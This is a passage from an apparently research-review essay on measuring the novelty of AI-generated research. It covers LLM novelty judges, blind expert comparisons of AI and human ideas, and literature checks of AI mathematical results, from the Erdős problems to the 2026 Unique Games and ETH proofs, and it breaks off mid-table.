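The same confound affects benchmarks made from these reviews. According to Liu and Zhai, RINoBench tests language models' novelty judgments against labels that combine the ICLR 2022 and 2023 ratings. A model could therefore score well by predicting which papers reviewers liked, and a low score would not show whether the model had misjudged novelty or quality.

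Sternlicht and colleagues tried to get cleaner labels from reviewers' comments on originality at ICLR 2026. They counted a submission as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted and ranked in the top tenth of its research area by average rating. Their less novel papers had to be rejected and rank in the bottom tenth. These requirements make the labels more likely to be right, but tie novelty even more closely to quality. They also removed experimental results from the abstracts, which eliminates some clues to quality, though probably not all.

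On these human-written abstracts, the best of six judges, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to both groups of papers. The weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 60.7. Giving the best judge five related abstracts for comparison changed its score by only 0.3 points, so it gained little from the retrieved prior work. Agreement with reviewers also depended on the prompt. Removing a warning not to reward trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Newer models may do better, but a model would also score higher on this test if it only got better at recognising good papers, not novel ones.

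Another benchmark, NovBench, evaluates the written assessments that models produce. Arleo, in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, summarises its main finding as "LLMs are better at expressing novelty than understanding it". A convincing justification, such as those LENS provides, is therefore useful mainly because a reader can check it. Information Matters' *Can AI really understand scientific novelty* (2026), an article on NovBench, calls for more reliable evaluation that aligns with human judgment. But closer alignment would not remove the confound if the human judgments contain it.

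### What the consensus might contain

Steyn is probably right that experts share some view of which papers are novel. If their ratings were random, no tool could predict them better than chance. It is still unclear how much of that shared view concerns novelty.

Some of the disagreement among experts may come from differences in what they already know. Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated AI-generated ideas as less novel when the ideas resembled their own. This isn't necessarily a bias, because an idea close to a scientist's published work really is less new, but it shows how much a rating can depend on what the rater knows. If most experts in a field have never read a neighbouring field's journals, they may all agree that an idea is novel when researchers in that field consider it old.

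Automatic raters may also respond to how authors describe their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles that UK universities submitted to the country's 2021 research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. In all four main subject groups, ChatGPT gave higher average quality scores to articles with such phrases than to articles without them. The gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour in 30 of 34 fields.

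This doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores, because researchers whose work is novel have more reason to claim novelty. Kousha and Thelwall therefore compared ChatGPT's rankings with the average scores that the official assessment gave each department, a rough substitute for expert scores of individual articles. Articles with novelty claims tended to rank higher under ChatGPT than under the department averages, which suggests that the claims, or something that accompanies them, raised ChatGPT's scores more than the human assessors' scores.

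Arleo, an independent researcher whose tool earned a special mention in the challenge, reports a more extreme case in which he gave the tool a fabricated paper with invented units, misapplied physics equations and no data. The paper scored 0.70, or "Moderately Novel". After he added a check for evidence and testable claims, the score fell to 0.40. The first score is arguably more accurate if novelty means only absence from the prior art, but an expert would probably give a score closer to the second. Arleo has not yet compared the tool's scores with expert judgments, but tuning it to match them would make it measure soundness as well as novelty.

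An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask two groups of experts to rate the novelty of the same paper, and show one group an earlier paper that contains its main result. If the experts are judging novelty, the group that saw the earlier paper should give much lower ratings. If the two groups' ratings hardly differ, they must depend mostly on something else, such as how well the authors did the work.

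The distinction between quality and novelty matters more for AI papers than for human ones. Liu and Zhai note that the two go together in human research, so a measure that detects quality can be mistaken for a novelty measure when people wrote all the papers. If an AI system learned to write careful, well-organised papers about known ideas, quality would no longer indicate novelty. A measure trained on ratings of human papers could then give the AI papers high scores, and the scores could rise with each new model even if the ideas were no newer.

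## Blind comparisons of AI and human research ideas

When experts rate a finished paper, the quality of its experiments can influence their novelty score. Several groups have instead asked experts to rate research ideas before anyone has tested them. In the most careful of these studies, some ideas come from people and some from AI, and the experts don't know which are which. The scores for the human ideas serve as a baseline for the AI scores.

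### The 2024 experiment

Many later studies build on the experiment in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one idea within ten days, and offered $1,000 bonuses for the five best. The ideas had to be about ways of prompting language models, so that they would be inexpensive to test. For each human idea, an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a competing one on the same topic. The system looked up related papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by repeatedly comparing them in pairs.

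Si and colleagues tried to make content the only difference between the AI and human ideas. Humans and the AI system filled in the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. They also reviewed a third set of ideas, which Si had picked by hand from the AI system's output.

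| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point. The difference in feasibility could be due to chance. Individual novelty scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 62% of the time.

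The 49 human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven came up with their idea for the study, and on average the writers placed their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system, by contrast, submitted the top ideas from a pool of 4,000 on each topic, although only about 200 of those were distinct.

The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with those choices 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a set of ICLR papers. In 80 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new.

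### After people tested the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote four-page papers. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

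| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. Their scores ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance.

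A fall in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, because the first reviewers often assumed that the method would work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because whether an idea works doesn't affect whether it is already in the prior art. Perhaps the first reviewers gave extra credit for novelty to ideas that excited them, and the second reviewers withheld it when the results disappointed. In that case, both sets of scores partly reflect the reviewers' enthusiasm. Or perhaps the finished papers revealed familiar methods behind unusual descriptions, which would make the later scores more accurate. Showing reviewers the finished papers without the results would help distinguish these explanations.

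Changes to the projects explain little of the fall. Six AI proposals called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions. For most measures, an idea's score before testing only weakly predicted its score afterwards. Ratings of untested ideas are therefore a poor way to predict how good the resulting research will be.

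Both studies covered only prompting methods and used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that is now several generations old. They are better evidence of the weaknesses of idea ratings than of what AI can do now.

### Scientists rating hypotheses based on their own papers

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger survey across biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the central question and its background from recent preprints, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated up to five of these, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated no human hypotheses alongside the AI ones, so the survey can't show which were more novel. But the raters were well placed to judge novelty, because they had recently worked on the exact question and probably knew the prior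 work well.

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but were more willing to adopt them. Each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity to a scientist's own hypothesis was associated with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower on a nine-point scale and a rated probability of being true about 0.3 points higher. The same increase was associated with about 0.13 points more willingness to adopt, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for the quality ratings. Scientists also gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty when deciding whether to adopt a hypothesis. The number of AI ideas that scientists adopt would therefore be a poor measure of novelty, because it would favour familiar ideas.

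The group also tested whether automatic measures could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. On 5,000 pairs, measures based on word overlap, embedding distance and how predictable the text was to a language model all performed near chance. This is a limited test of text distance, because the measures compared each hypothesis with the summary of its own background, not with a large pool of earlier papers.

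LLM judges that scored each hypothesis separately matched scientists' preferences only 30% to 43% of the time. This was worse than guessing, probably because the judges gave many hypotheses the same score, and ties can't match a preference. When Bao and colleagues asked the judges directly which hypothesis was more novel, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, but the answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

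The group's own model, trained on the scientists' ratings, did better, at 69% in biology. But most of the 26 models that wrote the hypotheses date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the group's model may misjudge hypotheses from newer models that write differently.

### When model judges and experts disagree

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions, which can be compared without judging a method. They used language models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 computer-science papers. Other models read the earlier work that had most influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's reconstructed question with GPT-5.5's best one and chose the less obvious one. The experts didn't know which was which. Two LLM judges assessed the same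 cases.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call the high scores from LLM judges a "novelty mirage". But their scoring method exaggerates how much the judges preferred GPT-5.5, because it won a case if any of its five questions scored higher than the human authors' single question. If a judge ranked all six questions at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win 83% of the time (five out of six). Its 82% win rate with Gemini as the judge is therefore weak evidence that Gemini preferred machine-written questions.

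That explanation can't account for the experts' preference for the human questions, because they preferred them even to GPT-5.5's best. However, there were only two experts, and they agreed in just 60% of cases. The human questions also had advantages, since they came from papers in the most-cited tenth of their subfields and were reconstructed by a model with access to the finished paper. The 2024 experiment compared AI ideas with researchers' typical ideas, which are much easier to beat.

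The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to one background paper. Embeddings did not detect this. When each case had one background paper, the human authors' questions were closer to it (similarity 0.61) than GPT-5.5's were (0.59). A measure based on text distance would therefore have ranked GPT-5.5's questions as more novel on average, contrary to the experts.

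The LLM judges could detect narrowness when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. In the same 50 cases, they rated the authors' question as less tied to a single source 82% and 90% of the time. When the group removed some restrictive instructions from the generation prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. But Gemini, acting as judge, gave these an average originality score of 1.90 out of 3, down from 2.39 for the earlier questions. This suggests that its originality scores partly rewarded narrowness. Both experts still preferred the authors' questions in most cases.

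LLM judges sometimes agree with experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge comparing pairs of AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test had only ten pairs, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

### Scoring ideas against later papers

Another approach avoids opinions by checking whether researchers later published something similar. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had the model Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas. For half of them, it could look up papers published before June 2023. Jiang then used embeddings to match the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the next 30 months. An idea's score is the highest value of this formula among its matches:

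0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citation counts are scaled from 0 to 1 across the whole pool, and the venue score is 1 for a paper at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea with no match scores 0.

Of the ideas written with access to earlier papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others. The first group's median score was 0.403, so nearly all of it probably came from the 0.4 given for a leading conference. In practice, the score mostly indicates whether an idea resembles at least one paper at such a conference.

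Among ideas written with access to earlier papers, those an LLM judge rated more novel tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang takes this as a sign that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the judge may be partly right, because an idea that closely matches later papers may have been an obvious next step that several groups were about to take, while a truly unusual idea may have no match after 30 months. Jiang acknowledges that the scoring has this bias towards conformity.

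The model's training data could have included some of the "future" papers, because it ended in December 2023, six months after the cut-off for earlier papers. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but the training data would need to end before the cut-off to prevent this overlap.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test. Six models with access to papers published through 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The study compared these with papers from January to August 2026, using a language model to check whether a proposal and a paper shared the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A match on a feature has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that feature, so rarer matches count for more. For example, the weight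 is 1 if half of the human papers match on the problem, and 4 if one in sixteen matches on the research plan.

Human papers don't match each other perfectly either, so Zhong and colleagues used the agreement among the 2026 papers as the human level. The models reached about 18% of that level. This comparison somewhat favours people, because a paper from August 2026 could build on one from February, while the models had no information from after 2025.

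The group also tested the objection that unmatched ideas might be good ones that people had overlooked. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, and rated the proposals with no human match lowest. The low scores are therefore less likely to come mainly from good ideas that people had overlooked, though the unmatched proposals could still include a few.

### What kinds of ideas models produce

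A model's ideas may each seem new but closely resemble one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that nine models wrote from the same earlier work. Another model sorted each idea by the research gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. People more often replaced one part of a method or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. The study didn't measure whether individual ideas were new. But citation measures give high scores to unusual combinations, so they could favor the kind of idea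 that models tend to produce.

Letting a model reason at length before answering widened the difference. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas that aimed to connect separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. But Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models. The results may be compatible, because Bao and colleagues measured spread among embeddings while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea, and a model can propose the same type of idea across more subjects.

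### Why these studies don't form a time series

The studies differ in their models, their human baselines and their definitions of success.

| Study | Human baseline | Models | What it can show about those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | Researchers' typical ideas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether experts find their untested ideas more novel |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | The same ideas, after testing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether that advantage survives testing |
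| Bao and colleagues | None | 26 models, mostly from 2024 to mid-2025 | Which AI hypotheses specialists find new and would adopt |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Questions behind highly cited papers | Six, with experts rating two | Whether their questions seem less obvious than successful researchers' |
| Jiang | Later publications | Llama 3.3 70B | How often they anticipate published work |
| Chen and colleagues | Ideas behind published papers | Nine, including Gemini 3.1 Pro | How varied their ideas are |

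In expert ratings of originality, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat researchers in 2024, and GPT-5.5 lost to them in 2026. This difference more likely reflects the later study's stronger human baseline than a decline in AI originality. The baseline may not be the full explanation, because *AInstein* (2025) reports a small blind comparison in which experts rated solutions from two open models as more novel than those in papers for ICLR 2026.

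No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models. The closest substitute is *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, under the same rules. In more than 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer scientists chose between two AI proposals based on the same earlier papers. The study converted their choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. GPT-5.1 ranked first. The study included no human ideas, so the ratings can show which model's ideas are better, but not how close they are to human work.

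Ideation Arena also shows that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. DeepSeek V3.2 had an overall rating of 1,099.5 on its own and 1,276.5 inside a system called AI-Researcher. The 177-point gain means the combination should beat the model alone about 73% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. The other systems built on the same model scored below the model alone.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked models to find analogies between a research problem and problems in other fields. Human raters judged the resulting solutions to be more novel than those from a prompt that simply asked for solutions from other fields 78% of the time. If both the model and the prompt change between two tests, researchers can't tell which one raised the score.

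IdeaTaste comes closest to a repeated test, because Zhong and colleagues keep a public leaderboard and plan to compare new proposals with future papers. Their early results don't show steady progress. In the field of machine learning systems, with the simplest instructions, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 had an idea-matching score of 4.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 1.4%, compared with a human level of 13.6%. Neither model was among the strongest of its time, so the decline is weak evidence about leading systems. Moving the cut-off date forward will also change the test, since one year's papers may be harder to anticipate than another's.

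A useful series of these comparisons would keep the prompt, search tools and budget fixed, and have each new panel of experts rate some of the old ideas again. Suppose a new model's ideas average 5.6 for novelty, the same as the AI ideas did in 2024, but the new panel gives those old ideas only 5.0. The new ideas would be 0.6 points ahead when rated by the same panel. But the panel would have to judge the old ideas against work available in 2024, because anything published since then could make them look less novel.

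The series would need more ideas than the 2024 experiment used. With 49 ideas per group and the same variation in scores as in that experiment, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 points, roughly what Si and colleagues found. Detecting half that difference between two generations of models would take nearly 200 ideas from each.

Testing the ideas would add much more to the cost. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, about $115,000 in total for the 43 projects, and gave each researcher three months. AI agents might now do this work faster and more cheaply. But if newer agents ran better experiments, scores after testing could rise even if the ideas had not improved, so the same agent would have to test the ideas from every generation of AI.

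## Checking AI mathematical results against the literature

It is easier to judge novelty separately from quality in mathematics than with untested research ideas. A proof-checking program such as Lean can settle whether a proof is correct by checking that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean doesn't compare the theorem with published work, so someone still has to search for an earlier proof.

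Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it is given. Of the 63 technically correct answers in the Gemini study of Erdős problems, 50 answered a question Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't detect this mismatch or show whether a solution has already been published.

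### The lost solutions of October 2025

OpenAI's announcement about ten "solved" Erdős problems began with a routine literature check. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered a problem into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The search was useful, but the announcement wrongly presented its results as new discoveries.

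Some problems listed as open on Bloom's site were likely to have forgotten solutions in the literature. Quanta Magazine reports that he started the site in 2023 partly because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In the months after the announcement, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through better literature searches. A forecaster who counted every problem in that column as an AI discovery would have badly overestimated the number of discoveries.

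### How the Gemini study checked for earlier solutions

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked "open". Aletheia's checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

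The group ended up with 13 correct answers to the intended questions, in four classes.

| Class | What happened | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found what seemed to be the first solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Aletheia seemed to be first to answer one of several questions in the problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people then found an earlier one in print | 397, 659, 1089 |
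| Literature identification | Aletheia pointed to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Five answers therefore seemed new, and eight problems already had published solutions. Aletheia identified the published solution for only five of those eight, so its search alone would have left three old results looking new.

To decide whether a rediscovery was independent, the group read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and checked that it had not taken the answer directly from the published solution. But a log can't show what the model learned in training. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source.

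Problem 397 shows how hard this is to rule out. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes formal proofs, together found the same one later. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both AI systems may have seen the contest question in training, or the counterexample may be simple enough for any strong solver to find. The result isn't new in either case, but it would be evidence that the systems can solve unfamiliar problems only if the second explanation is right.

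Other earlier solutions were hidden in papers on different topics. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, which was apparently written without knowledge of Erdős's question. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it, so a search for papers that cite Erdős would have missed Hall's.

The longest step was checking whether the answers were already in print and whether they addressed the intended questions. The count of new solutions had fallen from nine to five when the group published the study in January 2026, and it later fell to four. Feng and colleagues describe their published classification as an upper bound on novelty. They find it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the remaining solutions too, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and not thought them worth publishing.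 The AI's result would be less new if a published theorem already covered it, but not if someone had found the solution and never published it, because unpublished work isn't prior art.

The group also judged that none of the five answers was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The most interesting answer was to problem 1051, which Aletheia solved with a classical method. Human mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise the solution, which led to a paper.

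### Tao's list and problem 728

Terence Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, with caveats about how to read it. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones. Counting the entries therefore gives an easy problem that nobody had seriously studied the same weight as a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

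*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls Problem 728 the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously with no earlier solution found. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had produced a proof. After some feedback on this attempt, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a further response, and Aristotle used it to build a new formal proof two days later. The paper is a readable version of the proof, prepared with ChatGPT's help.

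Tao agreed that the proof was a milestone, but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that this proof and three others he helped to obtain closely follow human arguments. The solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The theorem in problem 728 was new as far as anyone knew, but its method could be traced to earlier work.

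That January, Tao also observed that the more of the work AI had done, the easier the problem or the less novel the solution tended to be. One likely reason is that the systems could finish only easy problems without help. Another is that mathematicians had often neglected the easy problems, so nobody had noticed that a solution was already in print. Forecasters could have discounted most autonomous results as minor if the pattern had lasted, but it broke down within the year.

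### From known tools to unfamiliar ones

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which none divides any other. People who had attempted it usually began by restating it in terms of probability. A GPT model solved it without restating it, but Tao told Nature that the solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result "reasonably interesting", which was not his view of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

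In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (about 2.5%). *h1* (2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that each problem is a Lean file with marked regions that the system may edit. Some regions contain the proof, and others can contain part of the statement, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Lean checks the completed file, so the system can make many attempts without a human grader, but people must still search for earlier solutions. The 2.5% isn't comparable with Aletheia's five new answers to 700 problems (0.7%), because AlphaProof Nexus works only on problems that already have a formal statement in Lean.

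The same month, OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement previously known, a rescaled square grid, gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, according to OpenAI. As *n* grows, the exponent falls towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI's model found arrangements for infinitely many values of *n* in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

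Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were known but that their application to this problem appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". He had little reason to understate the result, since his employer built the model. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. If so, the AI system may have succeeded partly by using known methods in a direction that experts had neglected.

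On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. A month earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* had reported no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by searching a predetermined space of possibilities. By the time OpenAI's paper appeared, AI systems had proved new theorems, and the open question was how new their methods were.

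### The Unique Games proof and OpenAI's October release

According to Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026 on the recommendation of a group of mathematicians that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The total depends on the unit, and 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 722 manuscripts. Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, is a partial catalogue that lists 188 papers in 103 families of related results. Not all the results had Lean proofs, and the day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 because of sign errors.

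The best-known result in the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns huge sets of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that telling whether nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once, or hardly any of them, is NP-hard and so almost certainly infeasible for a computer. It implies that for many practical problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard method's is NP-hard.

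Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them. Proofs in this area often encode each possible value as a string of bits that a test can check by reading only a few bits. Moshkovitz found neither of the usual encodings, the long code and the short code, in the AI proof. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively. She still thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

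Moshkovitz also found that the paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how its methods could apply despite known impossibility results, and that its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing". A citation-based measure would have relied on this reference list, which was a poor guide to the proof's origins. Her judgment of novelty deserves weight because few people knew the earlier attempts better. But she gave it within a day, using an AI model to piece together claims scattered through the paper, so she or others may still connect the code to earlier work.

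People had already proved part of what OpenAI announced. On 11 September, Dor Minzer of MIT heard a rumour that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. He and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had spent months writing up a proof of a related statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and they rushed out a 95-page preprint three days later. OpenAI's results were stronger, so the preprint doesn't take away their novelty, but by 6 October the prior art included this proof, which a literature check with an August cut-off would have missed. OpenAI's model probably did not rely on the preprint, since the rumour came before it.

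Aaronson's notes on other results in the release suggest that some went further beyond existing work than others. The new method for multiplying matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with roughly *n*^2.373 for earlier ones, and uses a completely different approach. Another result concerns what quantum computers can do with a suitable oracle, a device that answers certain questions instantly, and it was the opposite of what most experts expected. But many researchers had already been closing in on a third result, a limit on simple quantum circuits. All three count equally in the total of 372 theorems, although the last might have appeared soon without AI.

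### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method takes about

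2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where *O* hides a constant factor. Because log log *n* grows more slowly than √log *n*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*. The saving arrives extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is *n* when *n* is 65,536, which is no better than trying every combination. It falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2^256.

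OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the bound still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had AI models, not an automatic check, compare its Lean proof with the printed version. A novelty search should therefore cover both the theorem Lean verified and the one in the paper, because an earlier work might contain only the weaker one.

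Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, led the outside effort to understand OpenAI's proof. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Xu (许, 2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily article, that OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

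This work matters for judging novelty because experts can't trace a proof's ideas until they can follow it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. A simple proof is easier to compare with known methods. It might also suggest that people could have found the result long ago, but that wouldn't make the result less new.

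It can be much easier to tell whether a theorem is new than whether the method used to prove it is. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis, in a proof with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians had sought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so one hardly needs a literature search to know that the theorem is new. But nobody could read millions of lines of code in a few days and determine which ideas in the proof were new.

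The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The curves were new and the records mattered to number theorists, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, whereas the Unique Games proof seems to contain a new construction.

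### Rating significance and autonomy separately

A count of new theorems doesn't show how much each one matters or how much of the work AI did. The Google group behind Aletheia rates both on the scale in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. The middle level of autonomy is collaboration between people and AI. Of the five levels of significance, the second lowest is minor novelty and the middle one is publication grade.

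*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a different scale for autonomy, with levels from 0 to 5, and recommends reporting significance separately. A system at level 1 performs one bounded task, and a system at level 2 combines several. A system at level 4 formulates its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates the conclusions, within a broad area that people have set.

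The table places three results on both scales. The placements are inferred from what experts and developers have said about each result and are not official ratings.

| Result | Autonomy, Google's scale | Significance, Google's scale | Autonomy, six-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Essentially autonomous | Minor novelty | 1 |
| Generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | Collaboration | Publication grade | 1 |
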